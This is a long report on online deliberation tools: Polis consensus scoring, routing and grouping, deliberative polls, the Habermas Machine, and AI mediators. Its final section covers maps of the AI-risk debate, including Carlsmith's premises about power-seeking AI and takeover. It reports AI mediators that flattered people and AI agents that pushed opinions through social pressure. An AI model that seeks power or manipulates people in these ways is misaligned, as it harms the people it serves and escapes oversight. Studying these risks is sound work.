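| Statement | Group of 50 | Group of 20 | Score |
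|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot can suffer | 45 agree | 4 agree | 46/52 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Developers should publish their tests | 35 agree | 14 agree | 36/52 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

An ordinary vote count would rank the statements equally. The score favours the statement about publishing because 70% of each group supports it. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says the score is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it.

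According to the same page, the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five, so a convener can't compare scores between conversations with different numbers of groups.

Multiplying approval rates can also give odd results when groups differ in size, as Blair and colleagues show. Suppose there is a group of 70 and a group of 30, and 60 people in total approve a statement. If 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve, the rate is 60% in each group and the product is 0.36 (leaving out the added 1s and 2s). If 30 of the 70 and all of the 30 approve, the product rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group doesn't approve. Remesh instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which gives 0.60 and 0.43, reversing the order. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive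 Text* (2026) finds that the two methods give similar results on real Polis data, so such reversals may be uncommon.

The same paper tested whether ambiguous statements are more likely to win support from opposing groups. It found no significant link between ambiguity and support across groups in four Polis datasets. This is mildly reassuring, but a clear statement can still be a platitude.

The wording of a statement affects how people vote on it. In Taiwan, Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Nearly everyone wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers.

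Whether such results should be called "consensus" is a separate dispute. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) argues that Polis's developers have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. A Dutch convener told Connor in an email interview that their association stopped using Polis after one trial because the statements it labelled as consensus were unrelated to each other. The criticism of the word is fair. A high score shows that people in every group separately accepted a statement, which is useful to know, but they have not discussed what it would commit them to.

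### Which statement comes next

Participants can't choose which statement to vote on next. Polis picks at random, but gives some statements a much higher chance than others. A statement's chance is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements that the participant could still vote on:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes so far, a is (agrees + 1)/(S + 2) and p is (passes + 1)/(S + 2). E is the statement's "extremity", which is higher for statements that help to separate people on the map. The last term boosts new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes.

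Suppose a participant has five statements left, all with an extremity of zero:

| Votes so far | a | 1 − p | Boost | Priority | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 | 5.06 | 38% |
| 10 agree | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3 | 6.35 | 48% |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 0.50 | 0.92 | 3 | 1.89 | 14% |
| 10 disagree | 0.08 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 10 pass | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.0004 | almost none |

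The statement with ten agree votes has 121 times the priority of the one with ten disagree votes, because their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12 and the formula squares that 11-to-1 ratio. With 30 unanimous votes on each, the priority ratio would be 31² to 1, or 961 to 1. Passes lower priority even more than disagree votes do, so participants can stop seeing a confusing statement after a few people skip it.

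Extremity offsets part of this bias. The evenly split statement would draw level with the unanimously popular one if its extremity were about 0.83. But extremity does little for a statement that everybody rejects, since it doesn't separate anyone. (Blair and colleagues found that the 2021 paper and the code seem to calculate extremity differently. Gelauff adds that the database stores an agree vote as −1 and the exported data as +1, so such details are easy to misread.)

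The developers intended to favour statements that could build consensus. This saves participants from voting on hopeless proposals, but it also makes shared rejection hard to find. If every group would reject "AI companies should regulate themselves", that would be an important result, but Polis would rarely show the statement after its first few votes, and the consensus score would rank it near the bottom. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* mentions an alternative score that adds the product of the groups' disagreement rates to the product of their agreement rates. If 10% of each of two groups agree with a statement and 90% disagree, it scores 0.01 when only the agreement rates are multiplied and 0.82 under the alternative.

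Gelauff discovered that this formula had no effect from March 2025 to July 2026, because a bug gave every statement the same priority, as the software had done by design until January 2018. Participants in those months probably saw more unpopular statements than earlier participants, so comparisons across those dates need care. Across Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Researchers could compare conversations with and without the bug to see how much of this tendency toward agreement is due to routing.

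### Can anyone check the groups?

Gelauff compared the number of groups Polis had reported in each of 119 conversations with the number recalculated from the final votes. Both calculations allowed two to five groups.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 18% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |

The two group counts matched in 70 of 112 conversations. The fresh calculation produced more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in 9.

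The difference arises because Polis updates its results while people are still voting, and each update starts from the axes, centres and number of groups in the previous one. This saves computing time and keeps the display steady, but it also means the final groups can depend on the order of the votes as well as their content. The exported data contain only the final state, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from them. Random starting points don't explain the difference, since repeated runs from different starts gave identical results in about 98% of cases.

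The recalculated numbers show that there is often no single answer to how many groups a conversation has, even when two calculations use the same votes and nearly the same method. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are more correct. A matching number is also a weak check, because two calculations could both find three groups but put different people in them. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes, when they can clean the data and decide what they want to learn from it.

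### Other ways to summarise the same votes

K-means minimises the total squared distance between participants and their group's centre, so it may leave a few people far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent them. Grossi suggests "fair clustering" methods, which add conditions on how well the grouping must represent people.

Blair and colleagues propose treating every statement as a possible dividing line instead of relying on a single set of groups. For each dividing line, they split people into those who approve the statement and those who don't, then check how much support another statement has on both sides. They average the results over all the dividing lines. One of their measures uses the lower of the two approval rates for each dividing line. Another gives a statement a higher score if the people who approve it disagree with each other about many other things.

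They tested these measures on approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval and came first on both new measures. Polis's score ranked Bayrou 11th, because of where k-means had drawn the groups. In a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, the choice of measure changed which statement came top:

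| Measure | Top statement, in summary | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Polis's score | Prices will rise, and customers may spend less | 59% |
| Lower of the two approval rates | Businesses should have to pay a living wage | 63% |
| Disagreement among supporters | The new wage is an imperfect but good start on inequality | 72% |

A journalist could write three different stories about common ground in Seattle from the same votes.

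Blair and colleagues also hid some of the French votes and found that Polis's ranking changed much more than theirs. When they hid most of the votes, imitating Polis's routing to choose which ones, Polis's ranking tended to reverse. This test is probably harsher than a real conversation. If 15% of votes remain, a voter has about two out of 12 in the French election, but would have about 19 in a conversation with 128 statements. Their version of Polis's method excludes people with fewer than seven votes, so it could have removed almost everyone from the election data.

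Other researchers drop the groups and use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to choose a short list of statements that represents participants fairly. Simply listing the most popular statements wouldn't be fair. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that if 51% of people support one set of statements and 49% support another, only the first set will appear on the list.

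Grossi describes two better rules. For example, 60 people might approve every statement from one camp and 40 every statement from the other, with room for five statements on the list. A coverage rule counts how many people approve at least one statement on the list. Any list with something from each camp covers all 100 people, so a 4–1 split and a 1–4 split score the same. A harmonic rule gives each person 1 point for the first statement they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A 3–2 split then scores 60 × 1.83 + 40 × 1.5 = 170, compared with 165 for a 4–1 split and 137 for giving the larger camp all five places. The harmonic rule therefore represents the camps in proportion to their size, without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

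In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several ways of choosing statements, using data from Remesh. No method did best on every democratic criterion. A rule they designed, which combines balanced representation with a preference for varied statements, gave the best trade-off between representation and diversity.

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) tested what participants think of the summaries in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. It compared Polis's summary with one based on social choice theory and one based on abstract argumentation. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) explains how an argumentation method can work. People approve arguments, and moderators, participants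 or software identify which arguments attack which others. The software then uses Dung's framework to pick sets of arguments that don't contradict each other and that represent the voters.

Participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. This is good evidence against assuming that opinion groups are the best way to report a conversation. Their preference doesn't show that the social-choice summary was more accurate, since people may feel well represented by a list that leaves out how many others disagree with them. Venkat also says the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is ready for practical use.

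### What a headline can say

If a Polis conversation about whether chatbots can suffer produces two opinion groups, that is weak evidence that the public is split into two camps. Two is the lowest number of groups the software considers, and three-quarters of reports show two. There may be no gap between the groups, because k-means would also divide an evenly spread population in half. The result can be attributed to the public only if the convener recruited a representative sample and kept out fake accounts.

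The groups are still useful. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes them as a simplified representation that helps participants see where they stand and how people who think differently tend to vote. A divide between groups is more likely to be real if they differ on many statements, few people fall between them, and other methods put roughly the same people together. A convener can check all three using the exported votes.

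Reports of a divide may also influence opinion. In an experiment in *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), 1,212 left- and right-leaning participants gave their views on policy proposals, some after seeing charts of invented poll results. Those who saw a chart shifted towards the view it attributed to their own side. The effect may be weaker for Polis groups, which most people have never heard of, than for political allegiances. But Polis can show participants the map and its groups while they are still voting, and Small and colleagues said in 2021 that nobody had studied exactly how this affects their votes.

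The percentages for a single statement don't depend on PCA, k-means or the number of groups, although routing affects who voted on it. A safer headline would therefore be something like "Participants disagree about whether chatbots can suffer, but 70% want developers to publish their tests".

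## Do these tools bring divided people closer together?

Discussion makes like-minded people more extreme, an effect called group polarization, while organisers of deliberative polls report that people on opposite sides move closer together. Both findings can be right, because people in these two kinds of group hear different things.

If five people who all suspect that chatbots can suffer meet to discuss the question, almost every argument they raise will favour that view, so each person leaves with new reasons for it and few objections. Some may also want to seem at least as concerned as the others, and so move a little past the group's average. Both processes are weaker in a mixed group, where new arguments come from each side and members have no shared direction in which to outdo one another.

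Deliberative polls combine a mixed group with briefings, experts and moderators, so comparing their results with an ordinary poll's can't show which of these matters most. That makes the results hard to apply to Polis or online argument maps, which can be open to anyone and run without briefings or moderated conversation.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

The best-known case of depolarization is America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought a national sample to Dallas in September 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports that a research organisation at the University of Chicago recruited the 526 participants, all registered voters, through a random sample of addresses. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy.

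In *Can deliberation save democracy?*, the newspaper editor Bzdek (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of 26 highly partisan proposals, significantly so on 19. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%.

When researchers pick out the proposals that divide people most, the gaps are likely to narrow somewhat when people answer again, because chance inflates the largest gaps in any survey. But chance is not a plausible explanation for gaps shrinking by about 40 points.

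James Fishkin, who invented the method, attributes these shifts to Republicans learning that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates, and to Democrats learning what the bonds would cost. In both cases, the briefing or the experts supplied facts that counted against a position many people held. Nobody could write an equally decisive briefing on whether chatbots can suffer. This suggests that deliberation is more likely to reduce polarization in this way on narrower AI questions, such as what a testing rule would cost developers.

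In October 2025, Stanford applied the method to AI regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from the Colorado AI Act, which concerned software that makes or informs decisions about people, rather than chatbots. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use such software. (Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law, as the law firm Davis Polk reports.)

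The lab's summary describes the poll's design but leaves the opinion changes to a separate final report, so the summary alone is not evidence that party gaps narrowed. Given the sample sizes, a standard calculation gives the national comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of about 0.26 standard deviations, which is small. In Colorado, the effect would have to be about twice as large, at 0.52, for the same chance of detection.

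Changes in the gap between parties are even harder to detect. If a third of the national participants and controls belonged to each main party, the gap would have to change by about 0.64 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Surveying the same people twice improves these figures somewhat, but a poll of this size could easily miss a modest narrowing.

### Does it matter who is in the group?

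*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. The researchers tried to give every group at least one supporter and one opponent, and succeeded in 303.

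Participants spent seven minutes preparing in one of three ways. Some watched an irrelevant video. Others answered written questions about their own view, what they knew or were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest discussed the same topics with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral.

| Preparation | Changed their rating before the discussion | Narrowing of the widest gap within a group during the discussion |
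|---|---|---|
| Video | 17.4% | 0.37 points |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 0.45 points |
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.56 points |

The gaps, measured on a seven-point scale, narrowed after discussion in all three conditions, but the differences between conditions are less certain. The statistics for the video groups imply a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way. If the chatbot groups had a similar margin, the 0.19-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

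The only sign that views became more extreme appeared before participants had talked to each other. People who answered the written questions held slightly more extreme views afterward than people who watched the video (effect size 0.14). Li and colleagues connect this with the theory that people who reason alone mostly look for support for what they already believe. However, this result was one of many exploratory comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

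These results don't refute group polarization, because most of the groups were mixed and the measure of convergence would also show narrowing in a group that polarized. For example, if three members start at 1, 2 and 3 on a scale of extremity and all finish at 3, the widest gap falls from 2 to 0 while the average rises from 2 to 3. Participants also didn't simply meet in the middle. Across the three conditions, average support fell by about a third of a point for facial recognition and for the Medicaid rule, and barely changed for the broadcasting proposal.

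Every group in the experiment held a discussion, so there is no comparison with people who just answered the survey again. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even without hearing a new argument. This could explain some of the narrowing.

The chatbot did improve the discussions themselves. A language model scored messages on qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than video groups. The advantage was 0.38 in mixed groups, while groups without an opponent scored lower overall and showed no detectable gain from the preparation. A convener who brings together only like-minded people may therefore lose much of the benefit of a well-designed format.

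### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine tries to produce agreement directly. Tessler and colleagues set out the full procedure for a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
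3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on what that person wrote. The system converts these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. The system combines the rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the best candidates.
5. Participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements using the criticisms, and participants rank those too. They finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

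The whole process took about 15 minutes per question. The developers trained the reward model on participants' rankings from earlier rounds and the drafting model on highly rated statements from those rounds.

Step 4 has a large effect on what comes out. Tessler and colleagues mention the Schulze method as one way to combine rankings. If one candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, the Schulze method always chooses it. Here are some invented predictions for Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and a fifth person, Eli:

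| Candidate statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can't suffer, so developers owe them nothing. | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody knows whether chatbots can suffer, so developers should publish their tests. | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Chatbots may already suffer, so developers should restrict how people use them. | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 3rd |

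Only Eli ranks the middle statement first, so it would come last if the system counted only first choices. But Carla, Dev and Eli prefer it to the first statement, and Ana, Ben and Eli prefer it to the third, so the middle statement wins both contests by three votes to two.

Rankings also make exaggeration less useful. An earlier version of the system added up scores for how much each person would like a statement. Tessler and colleagues warn that people might then gain influence by overstating their feelings. In a ranking, Ana can put a statement no lower than last, however much she claims to dislike it.

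### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues published their main results in *Science* in 2024. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents and took place in April and May 2023. It calls the whole sample representative, but Tessler and colleagues claim this only for a later replication.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if they had no preference. The difference in speed was larger, since the system took seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. By removing parts of the system, the developers found that the simulated election contributed most to the high level of endorsement.

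People can endorse a statement without changing their minds. Ana and Carla could both accept the middle statement only because it leaves out what they disagree about.

The Habermas Machine experiments also offer some evidence that participants' positions changed. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided on the issues afterwards. When the same team repeated the work with a demographically representative UK sample, participants' views converged only on certain topics. These results are better evidence of depolarization than the preference figure because they concern participants' positions on the original question, which the software had not reworded.

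Minority opinions had roughly proportional weight in the first statements and more in the revised ones. In a group split four to one, the dissenter's criticism would therefore carry more than one-fifth of the weight in the revision. This might make the revised statement easier for everyone to accept, but a convener should not present it as a neutral average of the group's views.

Critics object to the system's goal as well as its results. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the developers named the system, saw deliberation as people giving each other reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that software designed to maximise consensus may conflict with this view, since Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that participants can't interact with each other directly. *Computation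 and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing society ACM's *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

These criticisms matter most if people want to understand each other. Ana could finish all six steps without learning why Carla thinks chatbots might suffer. The lack of conversation matters less if the group only needs wording for a rule that most members can accept.

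Research on AI mediators in other settings has had mixed results. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), AI mediators prepared people for a negotiation. Of the AI's messages, 36.6% contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of human mediators' messages. People who talked to the AI raised their ratings of how important the disputed issues were slightly (by 0.20 points on average), while those who talked to a human lowered theirs (by 0.36). The researchers saw this as a sign of entrenchment and rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more.

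*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) presents evidence that messages from an AI mediator can reduce disputants' negative emotions. This may make it easier for them to talk, but feeling calmer during a dispute is not the same as a lasting reduction in affective polarization.

### Who agrees to take part?

A conversation can look less divided because some people have left. Suppose 100 people are spread equally over −4, −1, +1 and +4 on an opinion scale. The average is −2.5 on the negative side and +2.5 on the positive side, a gap of 5 points. If everyone at −4 and +4 leaves, the gap falls to 2, although nobody has changed their mind.

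The people who join may also be unrepresentative. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that this is likely when participants select themselves, and it is the main reason deliberative polls start from a random sample. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people through a paid online panel, and about a fifth didn't finish in a complete group. Dropout was similar in all three conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

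Using AI to run a deliberation could change who joins. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly chose three tasks to describe as done by AI and described the other three as done by people.

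Respondents were slightly less interested in taking part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points or about 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected the deliberation to be worse, by about 0.22 standard deviations. They were especially wary of AI that summarised content, highlighted or structured arguments, or combined opinions, which are the main jobs that structured deliberation tools give AI. They rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones.

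The reluctance was much stronger among people who see AI as risky. The study's estimates imply that interest drops by about 0.47 points for someone whose concern about AI is one standard deviation above average, and by about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference.

For most topics, a convener could use quotas to partly correct for people who avoid AI-mediated discussions. The problem is more serious when the topic is AI itself, because the people who stay away would be disproportionately on one side of the dispute. A convener could then report broad agreement that the dangers of AI are manageable, partly because the most worried people declined the invitation. Quotas for age and education wouldn't fix this. The convener would need to ask people about their attitudes to AI before inviting them, and compare those who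 accept with those who refuse.

Respondents in the German survey were imagining a deliberation, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that experience could make people more positive. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did tend to prefer its statements, but they had already agreed to join a study, so we can't tell from their approval how many others would have refused to take part.

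### Does seeing an opinion map correct false beliefs?

People can also be wrong about how divided they are. In a survey by More in Common, a nonprofit that studies polarization, American partisans thought on average that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, but only about 30% did. Researchers call this error a perception gap. Correcting it would make the other side seem closer even if nobody's opinion changed.

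*Visualizing "We the People"* (Schirch and Goldberg, 2026) reviews research on whether charts can bring divided people closer together. In one experiment, people saw the same American election results either as a map of red and blue states or as a map in shades of purple that showed each party's share of the vote. Those who saw the red and blue map thought the country was more divided. Other researchers found that charts of overlapping distributions helped people understand group differences and think more positively about the other group. In a comparison of 25 ways to reduce partisan hostility, correcting misperceptions of political divides was among those that worked.

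This research is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a Polis map has the same effect. The map can show variety within each camp, but it also sorts people into separate groups, most often two, which may make the country look split in half, as the red and blue map does. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger.

Schirch and Goldberg favour displays of the full range of opinion. They describe *We the People*, an online conversation about freedom and equality with more than 2,400 Americans in September 2025. AI summarised long written answers into an interactive map of topics and opinions for participants and readers. Goldberg works at Jigsaw, the Google unit that ran the project with the Napolitan Institute, so independent tests of this kind of map would be useful.

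*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) uses a measure that would suit a test of opinion maps. Before and after a conversation with an AI, participants estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly Democrats and Republicans would agree with a statement. Researchers could replace the conversation with an opinion map and see whether the estimates got closer to the results of a representative survey.

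The comparison with a representative survey is essential. Suppose 30% of the other side holds an extreme view, but a reader believes 55% does. If a Polis conversation attracts unusually moderate people, its map might correctly show that 10% of the participants from that side hold the view. A reader who took this as the figure for the whole side would go from overestimating by 25 points to underestimating by 20.

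Measures of a person's own opinion need care because they can record moderation even when people are no closer together. The same study scores moderation by how far someone moves towards the midpoint of 50, including any movement past it. If two opponents at 80 and 20 swapped places, each would score 60, although they would be as far from the midpoint and from each other as before.

### Do the changes last?

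Most of this evidence comes from same-day surveys. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had prepared with the chatbot understood the other side's reasons better than the video group did, but this advantage was no longer significant after the group discussion. Li and colleagues think the other participants may have caught up after talking to real opponents, so the benefit may not have faded.

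By the last survey, participants in all three conditions had changed their positions by similar amounts, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on average. The chatbot seems to have made people reconsider earlier, but not more. The last survey came straight after the discussion, in a session of about half an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether people later returned to their old views.

Fishkin believes deliberation has longer-lasting effects. In a passage Bzdek quotes, he writes that it can create voters who follow their sincere policy views "even after a considerable passage of time". A weekend of briefings and conversation may well have more lasting effects than seven minutes with a chatbot. But people could vote in line with their views even if the two parties had drifted apart again. To show that the gap stays narrow, researchers would need to ask both participants and controls the original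 questions again at a later date.

### What is known about Polis and argument maps themselves?

There is much less evidence about Polis and argument maps than about moderated discussion. The trials of the Deliberatorium compared participation, tone and satisfaction with those in a forum, and the randomised trial of Polis summaries measured whether people felt represented. A less hostile tone is a benefit, but it doesn't show that participants moved closer in their views or came to like each other more.

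The closest research on argument maps concerns AI facilitators that use the IBIS format. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) cites work in five Afghan cities in which AI agents helped groups reach consensus. It also describes a complaint that IBIS-based facilitators write unnatural messages that reduce engagement and interrupt the conversation. Even a successful result would not show whether the map, the facilitator or the conversation had produced the agreement.

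Some convergence may come from pressure. The same paper describes research in which several AI agents together steered people's opinions towards consensus by increasing social pressure. A facilitator that kept telling Carla that the others had nearly agreed might shift her opinion as much as a good argument would, and surveys before and after wouldn't show which had caused the change. Researchers could privately ask participants for their reasons and check whether they still held the new view after leaving the group.

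Polis has some protection against this because participants don't reply to each other, but that also removes the exchange of arguments that might change someone's mind. An ordinary Polis report also can't show whether people moved closer together, because it records each person's vote on a statement, not their position before and after taking part. If 90% of every opinion group supports publishing distress tests, they may all have supported it before the conversation began. In that case, Polis would have been useful for revealing the agreement but wouldn't have created it.

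A convener could test fairly cheaply whether these tools bring people closer together. Everyone who signs up would first answer a few questions about AI and rate how warmly they feel towards people who disagree with them. The convener would then randomly assign them to Polis, an argument map, an ordinary forum or no discussion, and repeat the questions immediately afterwards and again some months later. Following up with people who dropped out and keeping the wording the same would help distinguish a real change of mind from a change in who answered or what they were agreeing to.

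## Can a map show where people disagree about AI risk?

A tool can be useful without changing anyone's mind if it shows people what they disagree about. AI risk is an obvious subject for such a tool. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of human extinction from AI below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it above 99.99%. These numbers alone don't show where the two men's reasoning differs, so people in the AI safety community have built maps that split such estimates into parts.

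### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

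Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked several people to review the report and give their own estimates. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of two reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Each percentage assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 25% | 65% |
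| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 95% |
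| All six (the product) | 5% | 0.5% | 30% |

Lifland's overall estimate is almost six times Carlsmith's, though they agree on the first and last premises. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth, where Lifland's estimates are 1.9 and 2 times as high. They could skip the question of when powerful AI will arrive and discuss how hard it is to make safe and whether people could regain control after a disaster. Aschenbrenner's overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, even though they agree exactly on three premises.

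The multiplication works only if people assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones, and Carlsmith warns that this is hard. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The chance that developers fail to make AI safe is 60% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. The chance that society then fails to correct the problem is 80% if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. The chance that both go wrong is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 27%. Someone who multiplies the averages, 40% and 55%, gets 22%, because they ignore that a failure to make AI safe is evidence that progress was fast.

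Carlsmith also warns that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the final probability. A cautious person who gives each of six steps towards catastrophe a 70% probability ends up with a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the map instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and the same person gave each of those 70%, the chance of catastrophe would be 88%. Carlsmith added versions with fewer premises, and versions about things going well, to reduce these effects, but doubted they would help much.

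Some reviewers rejected the way the chain divides the question. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, then head of an AI safety research institute, calls 5% much too low. Soares gave only three estimates (85%, 95% and 95%), which multiply to about 77%, and thought the argument for survival, rather than the argument for catastrophe, needed many things to be true at once. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave estimates for all six premises that multiply to 44%, but an overall estimate of 65%. The 21-point gap could reflect other routes to catastrophe or distrust of the multiplication, and the chain can't show which.

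The chain has nevertheless become a common reference point. The forecasting group Samotsvety discussed the report section by section, and the company Good Judgment had 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, review it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022.

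### From a chain to a network

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to build a broader model from the literature on AI risk, showing how different hypotheses affect one another. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis (Meyer, 2025), aimed to automate this work with language models. A language model first extracts the claims in a text and the links between them, then adds probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each claim a probability depending on which of the claims that influence it are true. In such a network, fast progress could be a single claim linked to both the difficulty of making AI safe and the difficulty of correcting mistakes.

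Meyer tried the method on Carlsmith's report and released a prototype as a public notebook. The prototype's accuracy is important because the argument-mining system that Pirozelli and colleagues tested missed most of the links in student essays, which are far shorter than Carlsmith's report. Meyer's thesis also discusses the objection that a network of probabilities makes guesses look more precise than they are.

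Even a perfect extraction would omit views that nobody has published. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report on 17 interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, makes this point about MTAIR and says that many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. It found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. For instance, seven of the experts accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

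Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, and Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 people in the effective altruism movement who doubted either the arguments for AI risk or the importance of working on it. Starting from these interviews, the two built an interactive guide with five chapters, on when generally capable AI will arrive, why it might not do what people want, why it might seek power, how it could be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. Most chapters open with an argument. Readers who disagree pick an objection, read a reply to it and indicate whether they find the reply plausible. At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's.

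This spares readers the objections they don't share. But the exchange normally stops after the reply, so the side that worries about AI has the last word, and a sceptic with a good answer can only leave a comment. Gates and Trötzmüller wrote that the guide couldn't replace a real conversation and might create resistance in some readers. Trötzmüller also had reservations about the rigour of some arguments. The two gave Stampy, an online collection of answers to common questions about AI safety, permission to reuse the material.

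### The "doom debate" tree

In May 2026, a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on AI safety projects, published a new map. They wanted a structure that people could accept whatever their views, so they built the map entirely from statements of probability.

The user picks a danger, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree then divides possible worlds at four points:

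- AI makes the danger more likely, or it doesn't.
- If it does, the danger comes mostly from a single dominant AI or from several.
- If from a single AI, that AI has an internal model of the danger or lacks one. A simple missile-detection program that could trigger a nuclear war would lack one.
- If it has such a model, it expects its actions to cause the catastrophe or doesn't, perhaps because it has made a mistake.

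A second post, also headed *We made a map of the doom debate*, defines the branches. For example, an AI is dominant if it affects the risk more than all other AI systems combined. Branches at the same level can't overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

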